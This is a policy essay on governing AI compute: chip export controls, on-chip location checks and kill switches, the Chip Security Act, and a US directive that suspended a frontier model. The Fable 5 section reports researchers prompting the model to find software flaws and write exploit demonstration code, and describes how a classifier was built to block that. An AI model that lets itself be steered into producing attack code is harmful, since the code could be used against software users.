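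The security case for export controls is strongest for uses that need a lot of computing, such as training a frontier model or running thousands of AI agents to look for flaws in an enemy's software. Keeping those capabilities from a hostile state for even a year could be very valuable. The case is much weaker for military systems that run on a few hundred chips. An army that wants a model to sort satellite images could train it within the November limit or on smuggled hardware.

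Some supporters also hope the controls will slow dangerous AI. The controls can do this only in the countries they target, where they restrict careful and reckless developers alike. They would make the world safer overall if American companies used their lead to spend more time on safety, but the November rule doesn't require that. They could also make China's government less willing to accept limits on its own AI, since it could reasonably suspect that the United States only wanted to stay ahead.

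The Diffusion Rule had more to do with safety than its replacement does. It made access to chips depend on security commitments and was meant to keep the weights of the most capable closed models from spreading. BIS has removed the control on weights, but the government can still restrict a finished model in other ways, as it later did with its directive on Anthropic's Fable model.

The controls may protect a commercial lead for some American companies, but they hurt others. Chip makers lose customers, which is why Nvidia has opposed many of the controls. American cloud companies may gain, at least in the five newly licensed countries. A Malaysian company, for example, must wait for a licence before it can buy advanced chips, while Microsoft or Amazon can import the same chips with some monthly paperwork. One argument for this difference is security, because BIS can more easily investigate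 and punish American companies. But it still gives those companies a commercial advantage, and local cloud companies will find it hard to compete if their chips arrive months later.

BIS gives both motives in its announcement: national security and a commitment to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes. The agency noted that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue it. According to The Information, the rule could also help the Commerce Department answer criticism of its record, so domestic politics may have affected the timing.

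### How China and the five countries can respond

China could carry out its threat of countermeasures by restricting minerals that chip makers need, though it has had reasons to wait while its leaders negotiate with Trump. Its companies can apply for licences, rent within the limit, or move more of their work to Chinese chips. They could also rent computing from data centres abroad that use Huawei's chips, which would give Huawei foreign customers.

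Malaysia has moved towards closer monitoring. In July 2025 it began requiring permits for the export and transit of American AI chips. Days before the November rule came out, its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. These records could help Malaysia persuade BIS to grant licences, and its government would learn far more from them about what is in its data centres. However, Malaysia would be collecting them largely to satisfy the US government, which would still make the final decision on each shipment.

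The other four countries face much the same choice. They can cooperate in the hope of quick licences, rely more on American cloud companies, or buy Chinese chips and risk American retaliation. The Commerce Department has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions. Brazil was the only South American country with AI chips in Hawkins and colleagues' census, so delays for Brazilian companies would leave customers across the continent with even fewer alternatives to American providers.

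## Can controls built into chips serve safety without giving another state an off switch?

An on-chip control is a function in a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware) that reports where the chip is, records what it does or limits what it can do. It would keep working after the chip is sold, whereas an export licence gives the exporting government little control after the sale.

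Some of these controls only send information, so a country that imports the chips loses some privacy. Others stop or slow the chip unless somebody gives permission. Whoever can refuse permission has an off switch, and the importing country could lose the use of its chips.

Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates how ready 20 controls were as of April 2026. "Near-term" controls need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to being built.

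| Control | Main purpose | Readiness | Does it create an off switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check from signal delay | Accountability for diverted chips | Near-term in software, requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware | No |
| Tamper-evident usage record | Accountability, and safety if a law limits training | Requires R&D | No |
| Licence that expires unless renewed | Safety | Near-term using existing security features, requires R&D to resist determined attackers | Yes |
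| Limit on connecting chips | Safety | Speculative on the chip, near-term in a data centre's network | No, if the maker fixes it at the factory |
| Remote disabling | Safety and export enforcement | Requires R&D, and speculative politically | Yes |

None of these controls directly increases the autonomy of a country that imports its chips, unless that country holds the keys. A location check might help indirectly, by giving a country such as Malaysia more evidence to support its applications for American chips.

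### Finding a chip by timing its answer

In a location check, a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the signed number. The signature shows which chip answered, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance.

The server then measures how long the answer took. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways:

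maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A round trip of 5 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within about 500 km of the server. It is probably closer, because cables rarely run straight and the chip takes time to sign.

Suppose the server is in Kuala Lumpur, about 1,900 km from the nearest part of China. A signal through fibre would take at least 19 milliseconds to reach China and return, so a faster answer indicates that the chip is outside China. Radio waves in air travel about 50% faster than light in fibre, so a cheat with a direct radio link could answer from China in about 13 milliseconds. A cautious inspector would therefore use 13 milliseconds as the limit. If the server were in Hanoi, only about 150 km from the Chinese border, even a 5-millisecond answer would not rule out China.

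The method can confirm that a chip is near a server, but it can't prove that the chip has left the area, because a slow answer may only mean that the network is busy.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100s. According to Ansari's paper, Brass and Aarne, who made the most detailed study of it, estimated that a few dozen landmark servers would be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years.

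The main way to cheat a location check is to extract a chip's secret key and give it to a computer near the server, which then answers in the chip's place. *The Chip Security Act*, a Foundation for American Innovation paper that supports location checks, concedes that software versions are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that they would still deter large smuggling projects because smugglers would have to fake the locations of thousands of chips. That is plausible, but *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, objects that nobody has tested such methods at scale.

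A chip kept offline in a warehouse can't respond to a delay check. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, therefore suggests using delay checks first, then sending inspectors or requesting live video when something looks wrong. A smuggler who keeps a chip offline would then at least attract attention.

### Records that show tampering

A usage record could show how much computing a chip had done or what it had trained. The H100 already contains counters, which Nvidia designed for finding faults. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a control because an owner can access them through the firmware.

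In a more ambitious proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, the firmware would periodically save a copy of part of the model during training. The chip would compute a hash from each copy, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors could later compare these hashes with the developer's account of the training run.

They would not need to examine every chip. Suppose a developer secretly used 1% of its 10,000 chips for a forbidden run, and inspectors picked 300 at random. The chance of finding at least one of the guilty chips would be:

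1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

Such records would mostly serve accountability, since they would give a regulator evidence that didn't depend on the developer's word. They could also help enforce a compute cap. But nobody has shown that the method is both efficient and secure for frontier training. Onni Aarne and colleagues estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and another four years to deploy it widely. If work began now, it would be widely deployed some time between 2032 and 2034.

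### Expiring licences and limits on clusters

An expiring licence is a signed digital message that permits a chip to do a certain amount of work or run until a certain date. In James Petrie's design, thousands of small security blocks across the chip each count down an allowance. When a block's allowance reaches zero, it disrupts the part of the chip it controls, so the chip stops working properly. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that such small blocks could also resist attacks that measure or disturb their power supply.

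Another design would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance. Intel has used a similar idea commercially, selling processors with features that customers pay to unlock. Denying a licence to a chip that failed a location check would combine the two controls into a way of disabling chips remotely.

Longer licences would reduce the disruption from an outage or a refusal to renew, but they would also make the control slower to take effect. If each licence lasted 90 days and renewals were spread evenly, a one-week failure of the renewal service would stop about 8% of chips. With daily licences, it would stop all of them. Long licences would also give an importing country time to negotiate if its supplier refused to renew. But 38,000 H100s can complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 90 days, so a developer with new licences could finish such a run before a refusal took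 effect. A licence for a set number of operations would avoid this problem, but it would depend on the metering that nobody has built.

A cluster limit would let chips exchange data quickly only within a fixed group. One proposal would restrict connections outside the group to less than 1 gigabyte per second, whereas an H100's fastest links carry up to 900. Such a limit would make ordinary frontier training very difficult without giving anyone an off switch.

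The weakness of a cluster limit is that developers have learned to train models with much less communication. INTELLECT-1, trained on computers in several countries, needed to synchronise only once every 38 minutes. By the time of the research Ansari cites, such projects had reached about 10 billion parameters, far below the 405 billion of Llama 3.1. A cluster limit might therefore slow the largest developers for a few years but would be a poor basis for a permanent cap.

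### What Nvidia has deployed

The closest thing in use is Fleet Intelligence, an optional service for monitoring Nvidia chips in data centres, which Nvidia announced in December 2025. Customers install the software themselves and can inspect its source code. It reads information from the chips but can't change how they work. Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* describes an optional location check based on signal delay.

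The service can also obtain signed evidence that a chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered. Nvidia says this works only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The service can monitor older H100s and H200s, which smugglers have sent to China, but doesn't offer this evidence for them.

Nvidia has made Fleet Intelligence less optional. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported in November 2026 that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require some specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool for US government audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia will also check that chips remain at customers' sites after delivery.

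The tool covered more than 100,000 chips by then, about 0.5% of the 20 million frontier AI chips Epoch AI counted. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers who refuse. Nvidia's strongest sanction is probably to stop selling to them, which would threaten a cloud company's growth but leave its existing chips running.

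### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. The first version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), from May, would have required location checks on exported AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. A looser July draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), listed site audits and company certifications as alternatives.

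The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Rehman (2026) explains in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism and lets it choose which kind. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly points out that "periodic" audits are easy to cheat if the owner knows when inspectors will arrive. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031.

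The act was still not law in early December 2026, but its chances had improved. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so companies might not have to use delay checks even if it passes.

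In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence weakens the claim of infeasibility, at least for basic tracking.

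The Chip Security Act would not require an off switch, but the clause its supporters cite would not ban one. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes says only that nobody may read the act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A manufacturer could still add one voluntarily, and Congress could require one later.

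Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Foster will propose a bill next year that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. This permission control would go further than location checks, so a foreign government that accepts the checks has some reason to worry about what might follow, although the bill may never pass.

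### China, the H20 and the fear of a hidden switch

China raised this fear before the United States had required any on-chip control. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors", or hidden means of access, in the H20, a less powerful chip Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips.

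Nvidia denied the allegation. In August, it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). In December, it again said its chips contained no hardware tracking technology.

The Chinese regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, and Beijing had a commercial reason to discourage purchases of American chips. But a buyer can't easily prove that a chip with billions of transistors has no hidden function. The American proposals made the suspicion more believable and could drive away Nvidia's customers in other countries. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, an opinion article, warns that Chinese companies would market their own chips as free of tracking. Buyers would then have to decide whether they trusted Chinese promises more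 than American ones.

### How a remote function could go wrong

Nvidia also objects to kill switches because hackers could exploit them. "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor," it said. A publicly documented control would not be secret, but attackers could still target any remote function.

The damage an attacker could do depends on what the chip control does. An attacker who broke into a read-only tracking service might learn where a country's AI chips are and how busy they are, which would help spies but wouldn't stop a data centre. If chips obeyed a signed shutdown command, someone who stole the signing key could turn off thousands of them at once. If chips needed licences that expire, someone who stole the key could keep smuggled chips running, and an attacker who blocked renewals could stop honest customers' work.

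Opponents of the Chip Security Act often cite the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s. It encrypted telephone calls but let the government keep the keys. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law says that only one commercial phone included it. The Clipper chip is a fair warning about off switches and government-held keys, but a weaker argument against a location check, which doesn't need access to a customer's data or the power to stop a chip.

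Owners could also attack the controls, because they have physical access to the chips. Ansari thinks that existing techniques can stop most companies from changing the firmware, but that a government laboratory could probably open a chip and extract its secrets. Doing that to thousands of chips would be impractical, so a state would do better to insert a flaw during design or manufacture. For an agreement between states, Ansari therefore favours controls that leave evidence of tampering over controls that are promised to be unbreakable.

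### Guarantee processors, open designs and shared keys

One family of designs, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), is meant to make a control useful to several governments. A small "guarantee processor" would sit with the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure and check everything going in or out. It could count operations, prove facts about a training run without revealing the model, or enforce a licence. If someone opened the enclosure, the processor would erase its secrets and might permanently disable the chip.

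Petrie and colleagues, who proposed this version, are confident that some form of it is feasible, but they say early versions may have to compromise on security and strong physical protection could take several years. Engineers don't yet know how much the AI chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through another processor.

The same team recommends building the guarantee processor from existing open designs for general security chips, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. Any government could then check the published design for hidden functions, but it would still need to confirm that the factory had followed the design, perhaps by taking apart a random sample of chips. An open design alone would also leave one government or company in control of the keys.

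Petrie and colleagues would address this by requiring all or a majority of a chosen group of governments to approve a licence. Who could stop the chips depends on how many governments must approve, as the table shows for a group of five that hold keys.

| Rule | Who could stop the chips? |
|---|---|
| A running licence needs all five signatures | Any one government |
| A running licence needs three signatures | Any three governments that refuse to sign |
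| Chips run by default, and a shutdown order needs three signatures | Any three governments that sign |
| Chips run by default, and a shutdown order needs all five signatures | Only all five together |

If every government had to approve a licence, any one of them could use its refusal as an off switch, which is what a country worried about its autonomy wants to avoid. Requiring unanimous approval for a shutdown instead would protect each member, but a government whose own developers had caused the danger could veto the response. A majority rule is a reasonable compromise only if no country thinks the others will form a bloc against it. China, for example, would gain little from a group made up of the United States and four American allies.

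The second and third rules would treat an offline chip differently, though they look alike in the table. If the owner disconnects a chip that needs a licence, it eventually stops, whereas a chip that runs by default keeps working because it never receives the shutdown order. Requiring licences is therefore better for safety, especially against smugglers, but letting chips run by default is better for autonomy.

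Shared signatures also wouldn't bind the manufacturer if it could replace the firmware that checks them. Changes to that firmware would need the same shared signatures, and inspectors would have to confirm that no other key worked. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which people often suggest as a model, avoids this problem because it inspects nuclear sites but can't switch them off remotely.

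Four of the eight treaty proposals compared by Koopmanschap and Barten include kill switches. But Ansari found no prototype of shared control over training runs, and no detailed plan for choosing the governments that would share it or for handling one that doesn't reply. New hardware also wouldn't affect the chips that companies already own, which could keep running without any government's signature.

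## When do safety and national autonomy conflict, and when do they help each other?

Control through compute works because there are few chip suppliers, and autonomy policy is meant to create more. Shared keys would let several governments control chips that only a few companies can make, but if many countries made advanced chips, a government that disliked the terms could buy elsewhere. The November 2026 rule on rented chips, for example, works mainly because a data centre that loses access to American chips has few good alternatives.

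### Why more suppliers make a restriction harder to keep

Suppose a ban on selling advanced chips to a dangerous buyer holds only if every supplier country enforces it. If there are n such countries, and each enforces the ban with probability p, independently of the others, then:

chance that the ban holds = p^n

If each supplier independently enforces the ban with probability 0.9, the ban holds with probability 0.9 for one supplier, 0.81 for two and 0.59 for five. With five suppliers, each would have to enforce the ban with probability of about 0.98 for it to hold with probability 0.9.

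The same figures can reassure a country that fears being cut off. With five suppliers, there is a 41% chance that at least one keeps selling. That chance is alarming when the buyer is a terrorist group, but it would help a hospital whose government has quarrelled with Washington.

This result depends on the assumption that the five countries act independently. If they always acted together, the ban would hold with probability 0.9, as with a single supplier. A treaty with inspections could bring them closer to acting together. Competition makes that less likely, because a supplier can charge more when the other four refuse a customer. Enforcement also depends on the target. All five might refuse to supply a terrorist group, but China, if it were one of the five, would be very unlikely to enforce a ban on its own companies.

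The model also treats all suppliers as equal. A country that makes 1% of the world's AI chips could break the ban without giving anyone enough chips for a frontier training run.

Most autonomy policies don't create a new chip supplier. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) gives the example of Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI models for robots and industry. It plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it will remain exposed to American law. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* describes the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act as an attempt to ensure that no supplier has a "kill switch" over sensitive public computing, but the act would leave most of Europe's dependence on American chips in place. The conflict with safety is sharpest when a country tries to make its own frontier chips, and few are close to doing so.

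The conflict also gets worse when a supplier uses its power. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, draw on research into how states exploit their control of networks such as international payments, and conclude that "coercion invites exit". Their best example is satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. The comparison explains well why even allies want an alternative, but it is a weaker guide to whether they can build one. A navigation system does much the same job for decades, whereas the cost of training a frontier model has grown by a factor of about 3.5 each year since 2020.

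### The Fable 5 directive

In June 2026 the US government gave other countries a new reason to look for alternatives. Anthropic had released two versions of its most capable model on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that used it to defend computer systems.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company on 12 June to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order.

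Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept running. Customers who used Fable 5 through other companies' cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the legal duty fell on the developer.

Legally, the order was an export control that required Anthropic to get permission before giving any foreign national access. Woodward and Rogoyski cite legal commentators who called it the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running AI model. Until then, the US government had generally not treated foreigners' remote use of American software services as an export.

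The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way to get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration code.

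Anthropic had an interest in that result, and the government never published its letter. Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the facts were disputed from the start. One security researcher who had seen the work called it defensive research, not a jailbreak. A single-source report said officials also feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic said the government never raised this.

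Whether the order was reasonable also depends on the standard applied. Hoefer distinguishes between testing whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do and testing only whether it has a dangerous ability. If Anthropic's tests were right, Fable 5 added very little in this case, and the order fails by the first standard. There is a serious argument for the second, since a government can't take a capability back once it has spread. But it could justify restricting nearly every frontier model, because almost all of them have some ability that officials could call sensitive. The Commerce Department has not published a rule specifying which test results lead to which restrictions.

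The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 was back online on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

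Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6, at the government's request, to partners the administration had approved.

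This case illustrates what a safety regulator can do through control over a few companies. The government stopped two models within hours and secured extra testing within three weeks. But it could not stop a Chinese developer from offering similar help with software flaws, so the immediate gain in safety was probably small. The later commitments may matter more than the shutdown.

### The reaction abroad

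Foreign governments mostly discussed the order as a threat to their autonomy. In *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, Nolan (2026) reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

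The European Commission said that such measures must "not be discriminatory", as The Decoder reports. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026). The Commission then had to ask the White House for access, because Anthropic could not grant it. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) notes that the order had cut off even ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which does the kind of defensive work Mythos 5 was meant to support.

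### What a restriction on a model shows about dependence on chips

Domestic data centres would not have preserved a country's access to Fable 5, though politicians often cite the model as a reason to build them. The United States restricted the model itself, and Anthropic keeps the weights, so even a country with 100,000 AI chips of its own would have lost access. A country with no chips could have switched to another company's model over the internet.

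The case is direct evidence about dependence on closed foreign models. It is also indirect evidence about chips and cloud services, because it shows that the US government will cut off allies without notice or published criteria. It doesn't show that the US government would close data centres abroad, which would require a different order and do far more damage, since a data centre runs many services besides one company's chatbot.

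A country with its own computing would still have had a fallback, since it could run an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights). Test results from July suggest that such a model would be less useful for cyber-defence than the leading closed models. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July. A week later the UK's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, published an assessment of its hacking skills, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarise. On 41 recent flaws in a web browser's software, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20. In a simulated break-in with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step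 28.5.

The fallback may also become harder to get, because in July the US government was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski sensibly advise governments to keep lawful copies of the weights and enough chips to run them, since a download site can disappear.

### How a state's own compute can make AI safer

A government can also use the chips that run its fallback model to test models. A safety regulator that can't run a model has to rely on the developer's word or another government's tests. The Kimi K3 assessment found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, which a government should know before its hospitals and power companies adopt the model.

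Testing takes far less compute than training. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes up one byte of memory, an H100 with 80 gigabytes can hold 80 billion of them:

2,800 billion ÷ 80 billion = 35 chips

A real test needs more chips, both for working memory and to run many attempts at once, but hundreds would cover much of the need. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national testing programme would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, including staff. Testing closed models also requires access, which the developer must agree to provide or be required by law to provide. The British and American testers ran the American models with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do.

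Having a domestic alternative also makes a safety law easier to enforce. If every hospital in a country depends on a foreign model that gives dangerous medical advice, the regulator will hesitate to ban the model. The threat of a ban is much more believable if the hospitals can move to a domestic service within a week.

A government can also reserve some of its public compute for safety research. If a planned EU gigafactory set aside 5% of its 100,000 chips, researchers would have 5,000, almost as many as the Isambard-AI machine in Bristol has. If these were H100s running at half their peak speed, they could perform about 1.9 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. Researchers could then train models above the EU's threshold to study them, work that is now mostly confined to large companies.

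*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed something similar for many countries together. Its "AI Safety Project", modelled on large scientific collaborations such as the physics laboratory CERN, would have substantial compute and get access to leading models through agreements with developers. One difficulty is that research into making models more reliable can also make them more capable. A publicly funded project could at least delay publishing results that were mainly useful for building stronger models.

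Governments could also attach conditions to other public compute. A start-up that wanted 4,000 subsidised chips might have to secure its model's weights, let outsiders test the model and report serious incidents. Such conditions would bind companies that need the subsidy, but a large developer with its own data centres could decline it. A government in a hurry to produce a national champion might also waive the conditions.

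Several technically capable states could also check one another's claims. In the Fable 5 dispute, the US government called a model dangerous and the company called the finding ordinary. An independent foreign institute with access to the model and the Amazon report could have tested both claims. A state with its own experts also needs to rely less on a rival's account of what inspectors found in a data centre.

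This kind of cooperation has limits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a study of how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. For complex technologies, sharing required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. Two governments could compare tests of an open-weight model fairly easily, but they would be more cautious about letting each other's experts examine their best closed models.

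### Access in return for safety commitments

A more ambitious way to combine the two purposes is a bargain in which the United States promises a country lasting access to frontier AI and the country promises to handle it safely. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) suggests that if the leading powers restricted access to their best models, countries that wanted access might have to run well-protected data centres, enforce export controls and guard model weights against theft.

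A country's autonomy depends heavily on how it gets access to a shared model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership of American allies that would train a model together. Users in member countries could either reach the model over the internet or be served by a licensed organisation in their own country that holds a copy. If the model stayed in American data centres, a new directive could cut everyone off again. Local copies would survive such an order, but they would give thieves more places to steal the weights from, so this option would need much stronger security commitments.

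The Stanford and Carnegie workshop in June saw an opportunity for the United States in such a bargain, and its memo named three obstacles.

- **Trust.** Many countries doubt that American promises will last. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and British users lost the model anyway. Written criteria for a suspension, a notice period and a guaranteed older model would help, but a future administration could still ignore them.
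- **Leverage.** A bargain looks most realistic for countries that have something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. It is unclear what a small, poor country could offer.
- **Different fears.** Many governments care more about jobs and development than about catastrophic risks. According to Stanford, the near-term risks that lower-income countries recognise include the loss of informal work.

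The difference in fears seems the easiest obstacle to overcome. A government that doubts the danger can still accept security inspections in exchange for access. It may enforce the rules half-heartedly, which is a good reason to inspect and to include risks that the country does care about. Lack of trust is harder to overcome, because the supplier would have to limit its own freedom to act in an emergency, and that freedom is the main safety benefit of having few suppliers.

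Countries outside the negotiations may also resent them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that proposals to govern compute already meet resistance from countries worried about "AI protectionism" and American dominance. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses a scheme that would share AI technology with member states but require them to restrict trade in AI products with states that lack a safety certificate. This would give outsiders a strong reason to join, but they could fairly object that other countries wrote the safety standard.

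Existing deals suggest that the conditions for access may shift from safety toward loyalty. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for access to American technology. Brookings describes a draft US State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, that would tell partners in an American supply-chain alliance not to join "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with the alliance. Washington may never send the letter. But a promise of loyalty doesn't make AI safer unless it also covers how the country builds and uses the technology.

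### Do more national programmes mean a more dangerous race?

The case for this view builds on MIRI's argument that fear of losing a race leaves less time for safety. Each new frontier developer adds to that pressure and increases the number of signatures needed for an agreement to slow down. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on national security, describes how countries seeking control of AI might end up in strategic competition. Its model is qualitative and assumes that AI becomes an instrument of national power that leads to such competition. The paper therefore helps explain how a race could develop, but it is not evidence of how likely or dangerous one would be.

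Some of the political reaction to Fable 5 fits this account. Semafor reports that European leaders united in calling for frontier models of their own. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, criticised his country for putting safety regulation ahead of building competitive AI. Washington imposed the restriction for safety, but it gave at least one foreign politician an argument for making safety a lower priority.

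However, most national programmes are too small to join a race at the frontier, so they are unlikely to lead developers such as OpenAI to cut their safety tests. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a CNAS index in which the 50 top-ranked foundation models all come from the United States or China. Brookings compares the EU's gigafactory programme, worth about €30 billion including the private money it hopes to attract, with the more than $700 billion that five American companies may spend on capital investment in 2026.

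Many countries don't need to compete at that level. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, told Nolan that the idea of a race "plays into the hands" of the companies developing the technology. She thinks Europe should build smaller, more efficient models, and doubts that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of an all-out race. Her argument is strong for everyday uses but weaker for cyber-defence, where the Kimi K3 results show a much larger gap.

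The effect on the race therefore depends on what a country builds.

| National programme | Does it add a competitor at the frontier? | Does it weaken existing control over chips? |
|---|---|---|
| A safety institute with a few hundred chips | No | No |
| Domestic data centres that run open-weight models on American chips | No | No |
| A frontier training project on American chips | Yes, if it succeeds | No |
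| A domestic industry that makes frontier AI chips | Not by itself, but it could supply one | Yes |

The first two kinds of programme offer most of the safety benefits with little risk of speeding up the AI race. A large coalition is the hardest case. The Stanford memo discusses a "third stack", in which middle powers would pool their buying power to support open models and a wider range of chips. Such a coalition might eventually train frontier models, which could either push the leaders to go faster or give the coalition enough influence to press them to slow down.

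For now, the United States could probably prevent the coalition from reaching the frontier. Brookings expects that the United States might attach new licence conditions to advanced chips or use its security alliances to discourage members. That would limit the number of competitors for a while, but it would also give the coalition a stronger reason to make its own chips.

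## Who holds to account the governments and companies that control compute?

A government that can keep chips from a coalition of countries has a great deal of power, and so does a cloud company that can close a customer's account. Most compute rules hold developers and their customers accountable. The officials and companies that control the chips face weaker checks, partly because many of the people they affect live abroad, so they can't vote against the officials and often can't sue them.

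### How control over compute can be abused

The information regulators need to apply compute rules can expose what people are working on. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the November 2026 rule requires chip sellers to ask about customer checks, and BIS expects them to keep records of those checks. A seller in California could therefore hold details about the clients of a data centre in Jakarta. Sastry and colleagues write that large stores of such records attract thieves. Developers now often keep their training compute secret, and a leak could show a rival how much it would have to spend to copy a model.

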